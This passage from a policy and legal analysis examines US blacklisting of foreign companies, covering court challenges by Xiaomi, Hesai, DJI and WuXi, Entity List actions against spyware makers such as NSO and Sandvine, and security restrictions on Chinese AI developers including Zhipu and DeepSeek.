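The two sides also disagreed about what "affiliated with" means. The Pentagon used a dictionary definition that covered any company sharing a common purpose with the Chinese state. Contreras used the usual legal meaning, which also appears in the Pentagon's regulations. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Neither Xiaomi nor Luokung met that definition, since the largest shareholders of both were individuals without military or government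 posts. Contreras accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but he noted that it had not used its power to list companies for two decades, which made it hard to argue that the listings were vital.

The rulings quickly led Nasdaq to withdraw its plan to delist Luokung. Xiaomi's Hong Kong shares had fallen about 10 percent after its designation in January. Hawes and Li report that the shares rose 20 percent after Xiaomi's court victory, presumably because American institutions could buy them again. The accusation of military ties doesn't seem to have put off phone buyers. In the second quarter of 2021 Xiaomi became the world's second-largest smartphone seller, though Huawei's shortage of chips accounted for much of that.

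### The government's retreat and the new statute

The Pentagon agreed in May 2021 to take Xiaomi off the list. The following month, President Biden's replacement order left out 15 companies from the earlier list, including Xiaomi, Luokung and GOWIN, a chip company that had sued in May and then dropped its case. Biden also removed some state-owned companies with no obvious military business, such as the dam operator China Three Gorges. Hawes and Li call these removals a tacit admission that the companies should never have been listed.

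Biden's order no longer relied on the 1998 law or on the word "affiliated". The SenseTime case suggests that the order's new test, based on the sector a company works in, is easy to meet. Hawes and Li doubt that the surveillance ground would survive a lawsuit, because the president's emergency powers still require an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States, and it is not obvious how cameras in Chinese cities pose one. No court is known to have ruled on this question.

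Congress had already replaced the 1998 provision with Section 1260H, which became law on January 1, 2021, more than two months before the Xiaomi ruling. The original version let the Pentagon list companies that China's army or another body under the Central Military Commission owned or controlled, as well as companies acting as their agents. It also let the Pentagon list any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Congress listed eight ways to be a contributor, including affiliation with China's industry ministry (MIIT) and "residing in" a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. Xiaomi and Luokung would probably have found a listing on this second ground harder to fight.

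### Hesai and the question of how military a company must be

Hesai makes lidar, sensors that use laser pulses to map their surroundings in three dimensions, mostly for self-driving cars and driver assistance. The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2024 solely on the ground that it was affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and Hesai sued in May. That August, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter relayed a Financial Times report that the Pentagon would remove Hesai from the list and that government lawyers had concluded they could not win the case.

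In October the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it, with a new report that gave four grounds as well as a separate finding that Hesai contributes to the Chinese defence industry. The lawsuit had therefore exposed a weak listing, and the Pentagon used the time to write a stronger one.

In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the second listing in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). He needed only one of the four grounds, which was that Hesai had built or planned development centres in Chongqing and in the Jiading district of Shanghai, inside industrial zones that local authorities promoted as places for civilian and military cooperation. Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. Friedman replied that Congress had written "residing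 in" and that he could not add a further condition.

Friedman examined the words "to the Chinese defense industrial base" more closely. The Pentagon argued that every military-civil fusion contributor contributes to that base by definition or, alternatively, that making a product with both civilian and military uses is enough. Friedman rejected the first argument because it would leave those words without meaning, and the second because almost every product has some military use. He also rejected Hesai's view that only suppliers to the Chinese state or military count. He decided that a company contributes if it makes a product or technology with "substantial military application", even if the Chinese army does not use that company's version.

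This test concerns the technology more than the company's conduct, and Friedman found that thin evidence was enough to meet it. The Pentagon cited a commercial database entry that did not mention the military and a laser article with no reference to Hesai. Its best source was an article about Chinese lidar on the website Defense One, and the government's lawyer conceded that the finding rested mainly on it. Friedman also gave some weight to two state-backed research projects that Hesai had joined. Hesai had submitted evidence that lidar from its American competitor Ouster had been found on Russian or Chinese military vehicles, presumably to show that the Pentagon was treating Hesai unfairly. Friedman cited it as evidence that lidar has military uses.

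Friedman and Contreras both described their review as deferential but treated similar open-source material very differently, largely because the statute had changed. Contreras needed evidence that the Chinese state controlled the company, while Friedman needed evidence that the company was located in a qualifying zone and that its technology was useful to armies.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman's decision because the Pentagon had not shown Hesai its unclassified evidence before relisting it. The judges did not rule on his reading of the statute. The Pentagon had argued that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing, for instance by moving assets into new entities. The judges saw no sign that Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew about the Pentagon's investigation, would have done this. The Pentagon also argued that a hearing would not have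 changed the outcome. Drawing on earlier cases about terrorist designations, the judges said they could not assume this because Hesai had never had the chance to reply.

### Congress widens the definition

In December 2024, while Hesai and DJI were in court, Congress amended Section 1260H. Several of the changes address the kinds of weakness the earlier lawsuits exposed.

| Subject | Earlier position | After December 2024 |
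|---|---|---|
| "Affiliated with" | Control or common control, as Contreras read the 1998 law | "In close formal or informal association" |
| Chinese bodies whose ties to a company justify a listing without any finding about military-civil fusion | The army and other bodies under the Central Military Commission | Also the police, the state security ministry, MIIT, and the agencies that supervise state-owned companies and defence science |
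| Government awards | Lei Jun's award counted for nothing under the 1998 law | Selection as a "Single Champion" manufacturer is a ground |
| Published reasons | Not required | Required for every company on the public list |
| Classified evidence | The statute did not mention it | The Pentagon may show it to the judge alone |

In its 2019 human-rights listings, the US government accused facial-recognition companies of helping Xinjiang's police. A close association with Chinese police can now make a company a "Chinese military company", so the Pentagon can cite the same relationship as a security ground without mentioning human rights.

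The first list with published reasons came out in June 2026. It added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, including Alibaba and Baidu, and removed 10 companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

WuXi AppTec's lawsuit was an early test of the wider definition. WuXi, which researches and manufactures drugs for pharmaceutical companies, had briefed the Pentagon in 2024 and stayed off the January 2025 list. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 on three grounds that the 2021 law did not name: indirect ownership by the agency that supervises state-owned companies, indirect affiliation with the defence-science agency, and indirect affiliation with the army.

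Boasberg found in August 2026 that each ground rested on a misreading. The Pentagon reported that a fund run by a state aircraft maker owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but its sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company. The Pentagon also treated WuXi as the partner of Chinese universities and an army hospital in drug studies, but the table it cited listed WuXi only as a third-party laboratory. The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for one study, and Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

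He also doubted that the statute covers "indirect affiliation," because "directly or indirectly" seems to apply only to ownership and control. He did not need to decide the point, and another judge could disagree.

WuXi gave unusually detailed evidence about its customers. Within weeks of the listing, several American drug companies paused work or moved it elsewhere, and a supplier stopped shipments. Two customers that ended or redirected programmes cited their need to keep or obtain government funding. Another law, the BIOSECURE Act, could bar federal contractors from using biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list, though officials had not yet applied it to WuXi. Customers were therefore reacting largely to expected legal consequences, so it is hard to tell from this evidence whether an accusation of military ties alone would have driven them away.

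### DJI's two accusations

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker. The United States restricted it first on security grounds, then on human-rights grounds, and then on security grounds again.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Act of Congress | National security | Pentagon purchase and use of Chinese-made drones |
| December 2020 | Entity List | Human rights | Supply to DJI of items subject to US export rules |
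| December 2021 | NS-CMIC List | Surveillance of Uyghurs | Trade in DJI's securities |
| October 2022, renewed in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Section 1260H list | Ties to China's military and defence industry | Pentagon contracts and some other federal contracts and funding |
| From late 2024 | Customs seizures | Forced labour | Particular shipments into the United States |
| December 2025 | FCC Covered List | National security | Authorisation of new foreign-made drones |

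When Commerce put DJI on the Entity List, it accused DJI and three other companies, as a group, of enabling human-rights abuses in China through abusive genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, or of helping to export goods that aid repressive governments. It did not specify which accusation applied to DJI. As with Megvii and Yitu, Treasury made a specific accusation a year later, that DJI had provided drones to the Xinjiang police, who used them to watch Uyghurs.

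The same Commerce rule listed SMIC, the Chinese chip foundry, on national-security grounds over its ties to the military. SMIC got milder terms than DJI, which was listed on human-rights grounds. Commerce presumed denial for most items going to DJI, but for SMIC it did so only for items uniquely needed to make the most advanced chips and promised to consider other applications case by case. This was probably because many American companies bought older chips from SMIC and would have suffered from a complete cut-off, whereas few depended on selling parts to DJI.

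DJI is not known to have sued over either the Entity listing or Treasury's investment ban. A lawsuit over the Entity listing would be nearly hopeless under the narrow standard by which Changji Esquel lost. The investment ban has little effect on DJI because it is a private company with no publicly traded shares. Treasury's listing was therefore little more than a human-rights label, and DJI had already been on the Entity List for a year on similar grounds.

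### The appeals court's ruling on DJI

After October 2022, DJI asked the Pentagon to remove it from the Section 1260H list of military companies. The Pentagon refused and listed it again in January 2024. DJI sued that October. The Pentagon relisted it in January 2025 and gave it a partly redacted report explaining why.

Judge Friedman upheld DJI's listing in September 2025, though he rejected several of the Pentagon's theories. He held, for example, that owning a company requires some control over it, not just holding its shares. In *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI*, the law firm White & Case took the decision as evidence of both the difficulty and the "potential viability" of lawsuits challenging such listings.

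DJI appealed on four grounds, and on August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected three of them. DJI's due process claim failed because of how its lawyers had framed it. A company can claim a hearing by arguing that it lost eligibility for contracts, or that the stigma of its designation was severe enough to shut it out of its business. DJI made only the second argument, pointing to two large customers that had stopped buying and several states that had barred their agencies from using its drones. Judge Bradley Garcia answered that a company that still led the world market had plainly not been shut out of it. Four days later, he wrote the opinion that granted Hesai a hearing, accepting the argument about contracts that DJI had not made.

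The judges also upheld the finding that DJI received state assistance. China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks such centres enjoy. DJI said it had never received any assistance through this status, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that a company with a long record of seeking subsidies had taken these benefits too. DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status, but the judges said the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every comparable company before listing one.

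DJI won its challenge to the finding that it "contributes" to China's defence industry. Officials had blacked out everything but the heading in the section of the Pentagon's report on this finding. Friedman had upheld it using arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. Under a long-standing rule, judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, and the redactions hid those reasons. Garcia sent the question back to Friedman, who may read the classified version and decide how much of it, if any, DJI's lawyers may see.

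A DJI spokesperson called the ruling a significant step, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. The ruling's practical value may be small, because the judges only assumed that the statute requires a separate finding of contribution, as both sides had agreed. In a later case the Pentagon could argue, as it did against Hesai, that meeting one of the criteria is enough.

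The June 2026 listing also gives the Pentagon another ground for defending DJI's designation. It describes DJI as directly affiliated with MIIT and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and indirectly affiliated with the agency that supervises state-owned companies. A company with such affiliations qualifies for designation without any finding that it contributes to the defence industry. The Pentagon added that DJI is a fusion contributor through its "Single Champion" award, its links to MIIT and its presence in, or affiliation with, a fusion zone. Boasberg's doubts about indirect affiliation would weaken at most one of these claims. The D.C. Circuit did not say whether the evidence supports the new grounds, and no later ruling on DJI's designation is known.

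### Winning a case and staying on the list

Hesai, DJI and WuXi each won a partial victory in court in August 2026, but none of the rulings took a company off the list. Boasberg's order only suspended WuXi's designation while its lawsuit continued, and he stressed that the Pentagon could relist the company with an accurate account of its evidence. The Pentagon itself removed WuXi in November. The D.C. Circuit found that Hesai should have had a hearing but left its designation in force while the Pentagon provides one, as the court had done in earlier terrorism cases. By the time of that ruling, the Pentagon had already listed Hesai again.

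A security listing is therefore easier to challenge than an Entity List designation, but the Pentagon's power to list companies has proved durable. Companies have won because the Pentagon misread its sources, withheld its explanation or skipped a hearing, all of which it can correct. A loss over the meaning of the statute is harder for the Pentagon to fix by itself, but Congress can change the statute, and the new law did not keep Contreras's narrow reading of "affiliated". No judge in these cases found that national security was an improper reason for the list.

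The cases that reach court are also not a representative sample. Suing makes most sense for companies with American customers or investors and a good argument, so these cases may make the Pentagon's evidence look weaker than it is across all 188 entities. Many state-owned arms and aircraft companies on the list would have little hope of showing that they lack military ties.

Hawes and Li, whose research had a grant from the Australia-China Relations Institute at their university, argue that careless listings let Beijing accuse Washington of ignoring the rule of law. Their evidence is strong for Trump's first lists, where the errors are documented. Shi proposes a broader reform, making APA review the minimum for all American lists. Many listed companies are foreign and can't rely on the US Constitution when APA arguments fail. European Union courts, by contrast, hear challenges from companies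 of any nationality and require the authorities to give reasons, disclose evidence and meet a real standard of proof. Shi's reform would expose human-rights listings on the Entity List to the scrutiny that Xiaomi's designation failed. Commerce's 2020 notice on DJI could be among the first to fail, since it gave no facts about the company.

### What each measure did to DJI

The Entity listing did not stop Americans from buying DJI's drones, because it restricts only what DJI can buy. The D.C. Circuit cited congressional testimony from February 2025, more than four years after the listing, that DJI held 90 percent of the global consumer market and nearly 70 percent of the whole drone sector. DJI might have done better with free access to American parts, but there is no obvious drop in its market share to attribute to the human-rights accusation.

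DJI's share of drones flying in the United States was even higher. Research for the Federal Aviation Administration, described by DroneXL (2026), found that DJI made more than 96 percent of the drone platforms that sensors detected at 64 sites. Skydio, an American maker that had lobbied for restrictions on DJI, made slightly more than 1 percent. The sensors miss drones that don't broadcast an identification signal, including many home-built ones. The figure also includes many drones bought years earlier, so it would fall slowly if new sales dropped. Estimates of DJI's share of sales range from 76 to 90 percent.

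Because of the Pentagon's list, DJI lost the two customers it told the court about, and probably others that gave no reason. State bans are harder to attribute to the list, because states had their own security concerns about Chinese drones.

Customs seizures show that a human-rights law can reduce sales in America if it applies to imports. Customs officers repeatedly seized DJI shipments under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, according to Covering Companies (2025), a site run by a New York journalism school. DJI denies using forced labour. Imports of its crop-spraying drones dropped suddenly in 2025, though tariffs rose in the same period, so the seizures may not explain the whole drop. Eric Ringer, who founded a company that makes software for American drone makers, told AgFunderNews' *DJI* that the market share of American-made spray drones nearly quadrupled that year, but two other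 Chinese makers, XAG and EAVision, gained most. Restricting DJI mostly sent farmers to its Chinese rivals, which would undercut any aim of moving them away from Chinese suppliers.

The FCC's measure is broader, covering all foreign-made drones. In December 2024 Congress ordered a security review of DJI's equipment and required that DJI be added to the Covered List if no agency completed one within a year. DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 asking them to begin, but none did, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On December 21, two days before the deadline, an interagency body convened by the White House determined that foreign-made drones posed a security risk. The next day the FCC added new models of these drones and their critical components to the Covered List. Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Restricts Authorization of Foreign-Made Drones and Critical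 Components* (2026) called the step "surprising and unprecedented".

The stated security reason concerns where a drone was made, not anything DJI did. Shops may keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners may keep flying them, as UC Agriculture and Natural Resources has told California's farmers. DJI estimated that the FCC's action could cost it $1.5 billion in American sales in 2026. DJI is an interested party, but it depends on frequent new models and clearly has much to lose.

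DJI has asked the FCC to reconsider its restrictions and has petitioned the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026) argues that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. No outcome is known. Even a complete victory over the Pentagon would not bring DJI's new models back to American shops, because the August ruling left the FCC's restrictions in place (McNabb, 2026).

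### Allied governments and DJI

No allied government is known to have banned exports to DJI or to have cited Xinjiang when restricting its drones. Allied restrictions concern governments' own purchases. In September 2020, three months before DJI's Entity listing, Japan tightened security checks on the drones its agencies buy, without naming DJI. Australia's defence department stopped using DJI's products in May 2023 while it reviewed their security, soon after the argument there over Hikvision and Dahua cameras. India, a US partner but not a treaty ally, banned most imports of finished foreign drones in 2022, mainly to build up its own industry.

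DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it did not want its drones used in combat, but Ukrainian forces kept buying them through other channels, often with donated money. The war in Ukraine supported the Pentagon's argument that DJI's technology has military uses, but it also made allied governments that backed Ukraine less likely to want the supply cut off. The FCC has since given those governments a grievance of their own, because its ban on new foreign-made drones also covers drones from allied countries.

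## Spyware and network-monitoring firms: human-rights listings outside China

The companies discussed so far are Chinese, so American accusations of human-rights abuse against them could also serve Washington's rivalry with Beijing. Between 2021 and 2024, Commerce also put five companies from friendly countries on the Entity List after they had helped governments spy on critics. NSO Group, Candiru, Intellexa and Cytrox sell spyware that secretly takes over a target's phone. Sandvine makes equipment that monitors and filters internet traffic.

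| Company | Based in | Listed | Conduct cited in the notice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group, Candiru | Israel | November 2021 | Supplying spyware that governments used against officials, journalists and activists | No removal announced |
| Intellexa, Cytrox | Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia | July 2023 | Trafficking in cyber exploits | No removal announced |
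| Sandvine | Canada | February 2024 | Supplying Egypt with technology for web monitoring and censorship | Removed in October 2024 |

### How the notices mix the two reasons

In its 2021 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security accused NSO and Candiru of supplying spyware that foreign governments used to "maliciously target government officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics, and embassy workers". This list of targets suggests both a human-rights complaint (journalists and activists) and a security one (officials and embassy workers). The notice does not use the words "human rights", but the bureau's press release, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), does. The release said the tools enabled "transnational repression", meaning the pursuit of dissidents abroad.

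In the same notice, the interagency committee listed a Russian and a Singaporean company expressly for acting against US national security. Both traded in exploits, which are techniques for breaking into computers through software flaws. In July 2023 the committee used almost the same wording to list Intellexa and Cytrox, whose Predator spyware competes with NSO's Pegasus. According to the Federal Register notice, they trafficked in exploits, "threatening the privacy and security of individuals and organizations worldwide". The notice did not mention journalists, activists or any government customer. The link to repression again came from the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Four Entities to Entity List for Trafficking in Cyber Exploits* (2023).

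Commerce therefore described two similar products in quite different terms within two years, but it applied the same licence requirement and presumption of denial in both cases.

Sandvine's notice comes closest to giving a purely human-rights reason. The company sells deep packet inspection technology, which examines internet traffic passing through a network and can block or redirect it. According to the Federal Register (2024) notice, Sandvine supplied this technology to Egypt's government, which used it "to block news as well as target political actors and human rights activists". The committee named no American victim or military use, but still called the activity contrary to US "national security and foreign policy interests".

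The Sandvine and Intellexa cases also overlap. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had used Sandvine equipment in Egypt to redirect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, who was seeking the presidency, to a site that tried to install Intellexa's Predator spyware.

The Treasury added asset freezes on people and companies linked to Intellexa in March and September 2024. These were the first US sanctions over the alleged misuse of phone spyware, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025). The Treasury imposed them under its powers against malicious cyber activity rather than its Magnitsky-style human-rights programme. It cited the repression of dissidents and warned of "distinct and growing security risks to the United States", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Lifts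 Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026).

### How Sandvine got off the list

Commerce removed Sandvine eight months after listing it. The company had hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to advise it on what to change and to argue its case to officials. Its investors pushed through a change of owners and board. Sandvine said it would stop operating in non-democracies and in countries where the threat to digital rights was too high. By then it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. It also promised part of its profits to rights groups and set up an ethics committee to vet sales.

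The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), which formally removed Sandvine, gives almost no explanation. It refers only to information that BIS received and a review by the committee, which must have voted unanimously. The reasons are in a press release, BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), in which Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, called the case a clear example of how the list can "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights and digital safety".

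Officials relied heavily on Sandvine's promises when they removed it from the list. Its contracts with the Egyptian government, the customer named in the notice, were to run until March 31, 2025, five months after the removal, and its other Egyptian contracts until the end of that year. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms but objected to removing a company because of promises in a press release. It asked Washington to publish criteria for delisting and to put delisted companies on probation, with public reports and relisting if they failed to comply.

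The Commerce and State Departments promised to monitor the commitments. Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks (2026), wrote to Access Now that Sandvine sends the US government periodic reports on its compliance, so officials depend at least partly on the company's own account. They have published no audit. AppLogic also wrote that Sandvine had left Egypt and more than 20 other non-democracies by December 31, 2025, and that neither company owns hardware in Egypt. In February 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other rights groups complained that AppLogic had still not been fully open about the withdrawal or offered remedies to the people affected (CPJ (2026)).

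Even so, this outcome is unusual among the cases here because the company changed the conduct that got it listed. Commerce had accused it of selling to a particular government, so it could stop those sales, and most of its business could survive in democracies. A company that the Pentagon lists because a Chinese state body owns part of it has no comparable way to reform without changing its owners. The difference depends more on the type of accusation than on whether the rationale is human rights or security, since a company listed for supplying a foreign army could also stop supplying it.

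The same rule also removed Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker that Commerce had listed in July 2020, alongside Changji Esquel, over the forced labour of Muslim minorities, so the removal was not simply a favour to a Canadian company. Human-rights listings of Chinese companies can therefore end even while relations with Beijing are poor. But Commerce had not accused Bitland of helping the police watch anyone. Commerce also did not explain what Bitland had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reformed or showed that the accusation was mistaken.

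### NSO's campaign

NSO has tried unsuccessfully to get off the list since 2021. It spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. In late 2025, American investors bought control of the company, and David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. Interviewed in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025), Friedman called the listing political and blamed Biden officials who were "not particularly strong supporters of Israel".

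Friedman mainly argues that NSO will make America safer. NSO has made a similar argument in court, saying it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American law-enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus. It also says it now has strong procedures against misuse, but it has announced nothing like Sandvine's withdrawal from dozens of countries. NSO's main argument, that its product is useful to the United States, answers a security complaint much better than a human-rights one.

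The Trump administration may be receptive. In a May 2026 letter, Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department about its contacts with NSO. According to Lee (2026), the Department of Homeland Security had already revived a contract with the maker of a similar product. President Biden's 2023 order still bars federal agencies from using spyware that threatens national security or that foreign actors have used for human-rights abuses. His administration also warned that an American purchase of NSO would raise counterintelligence concerns.

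Commerce does not appear to have removed NSO from the list. It neither added nor removed anyone in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Listings had resumed by November, when it added seven Southeast Asian companies amid suspicions that AI chips were reaching China (International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026)). The unanimity rule or inertia may be keeping NSO on the list, so its five years there do not show that the Trump administration supports the human-rights reason for listing it.

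New allegations in Poland have made NSO's case harder. On December 1, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the previous government's use of Pegasus. The next day Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO "had full access" to what that government had collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has repeatedly rejected such claims. Friedman compares the company to an arms maker that does not fire the gun, but that defence would be much weaker if Tusk is right. Sandvine's remedy would also have been limited here, because leaving non-democracies would not have ended a contract with an EU member.

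### What the listing did to NSO

Friedman acknowledged that NSO had lost clients and revenue because of the listing. Lee's letter describes a "financial freefall" in which the company nearly defaulted on $500 million of debt. Much of this damage probably came from lenders and customers who left even though the listing did not require them to.

However, NSO faced other pressures at about the same time. In July 2021, four months before the listing, a group of news organisations published an investigation into Pegasus's alleged targets around the world. Apple sued NSO that November. WhatsApp had sued in 2019, and in October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Israel's response also hurt NSO, as the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported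 weeks after the American notice that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Few allied governments restricted a listed company's business as much in any of these cases, but Israel did so through export licensing and without endorsing the accusation.

### The people who left Intellexa

On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. Sara Hamou, an expert in offshore companies, had been on the SDN List since March 2024, and Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi since September 2024, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. The official notice gave no reason. A US official told CyberScoop that each had petitioned for removal and had shown that they had taken steps to separate from Intellexa.

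The Treasury kept its sanctions on the rest of the group, including its founder, Tal Dilian, and the Entity listings stayed in force. According to the official, the three got off the list much as Sandvine had, by ending the connection that had put them there. The Treasury published even less evidence than Commerce had. Removing the three did not withdraw the accusation against Intellexa or settle whether the company had changed. Amnesty International had reported that same month that Intellexa could apparently access its customers' Predator systems remotely.

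### What allies signed

No allied government appears to have published a blacklist entry for any of the five companies. Allies instead signed general commitments. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, with support from Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands. Its code of conduct followed in March 2023, and 24 governments besides the United States endorsed it. Half were EU members, including France, Germany and Spain, and the others included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

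Under the voluntary code, governments promise to consider human rights when they review exports of goods and software that could enable serious abuses, and to share information about the risks. They do not have to refuse any particular sale or copy each other's listings. Of the countries where Commerce had listed or would soon list these companies' offices, Canada and North Macedonia were among the first endorsers, but Israel, Greece, Hungary and Ireland were not.

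The United States and ten other governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Sweden, issued a separate joint statement on commercial spyware the same week. The group had 21 members by September 2024. They promised to control their own use of spyware and prevent exports to buyers likely to misuse it, and they described the problem as one of both security and human rights. Poland and Ireland joined in March 2024. Three months earlier, Tusk's government had replaced a Polish government accused of using Pegasus on its opponents, and these domestic victims probably mattered more to Poland's decision to join than American persuasion did.

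The EU also has a binding rule, Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which covers surveillance items not already on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if its government tells it that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The rule does not cover sales between EU countries, or spyware that an EU government buys from Israel.

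In practice, the regulation's effect depends on the government that issues the licence. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, as the Greek government later confirmed to the New York Times. EU reports give totals for surveillance licences and refusals without naming companies, and no signatory of the code appears to have publicly attributed a refusal to it. Enforcement against individual companies has mostly relied on ordinary law. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the Munich spyware maker FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence.

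Human-rights arguments thus drew many signatures but led to little visible action against the companies Washington had named. The record of Magnitsky-style sanctions gives reason to expect this, since most of those companies were based in friendly countries.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Rivalry with China cannot explain these listings, but security concerns still could. Pegasus customers had targeted American embassy staff, so Washington had a reason to act against NSO even without any concern for foreign journalists. Only Sandvine's notice lacks an obvious security grievance, and one company is weak evidence for a general claim.

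The products also differ, since spyware is made to break into a phone without its owner's consent, while a facial-recognition program or language model has many lawful buyers. The EU rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, facial recognition can qualify, but an exporter of general-purpose AI software would have a good argument that its product does not.

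The effect of a listing depends mostly on the company's size and market. NSO sold to foreign governments and depended on foreign lenders, and Sandvine needed American technology and had valuable customers in democracies. SenseTime and iFlytek earn most of their money in China, and SenseTime could raise capital from Chinese state funds after its listing. To follow Sandvine's example, they would have to stop selling surveillance technology to Chinese police.

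## Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba: security restrictions on AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots and rented servers have fewer identifiable victims than spyware does. Since January 2025 Washington has restricted several Chinese companies that build general-purpose AI models or supply computing power for them, almost always on security grounds. It also held back from listing other companies, even though officials had already approved the listings, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. This period is therefore a good test of whether a security rationale protects a restriction from political bargaining.

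### Zhipu, the Beijing Academy and Inspur

Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM family of language models. On January 16, 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List. Its one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register was that the companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The department named no military customer, contract or product. Entity List notices can be vague under either rationale, and the public case against Zhipu was as thin as the 2019 human-rights case against the facial-recognition companies.

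President Trump's Commerce Department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025 for seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation. It said the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

The same Federal Register notice listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. Commerce had listed only the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023. The China newsletter Sinocism called the omission of the subsidiaries a known loophole and expected closing it to cost big American chip companies revenue.

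Commerce cited military reasons for restricting all these companies, but the restrictions differ. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for Zhipu and the academy, and has a policy of refusing them for the Inspur units. It also applied the foreign direct product rule, which had cut off much of Huawei's chip supply, to the academy and Inspur but not to Zhipu. SenseTime and three other companies that Commerce first listed over Xinjiang have faced a similar rule since 2022.

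Several companies listed for human-rights reasons formally face tighter terms than Zhipu, which the Commerce Department accused of strengthening China's army. The difference matters less in practice because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies.

### The accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by its founder's hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. The model's low cost and strong performance alarmed investors in American technology companies. That June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes this accusation as the core of the American case. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get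 around chip controls, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers.

The official was anonymous and published no evidence. The procurement records are also ambiguous. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an army hospital can download them and run the model without contacting the company. Actively helping the military would be much more serious, but outsiders cannot check the claim that DeepSeek did so.

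### How other governments restricted DeepSeek

Other governments had begun restricting DeepSeek months before that interview. Most acted on data protection or security grounds, and some also complained about the content of the model's answers.

| Date (2025) | Who acted | Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Italy's data protection authority | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection |
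| January and February | Taiwan | Ban in government agencies | Security, with concerns about censorship |
| February | Australia | Removal from federal government devices | Security |
| February | South Korean ministries, including defence | Block on their own computers | Security |
| February to April | South Korea's privacy commission | Suspension of new downloads | Data protection |
| February | Canada | Restriction on government devices | Privacy |
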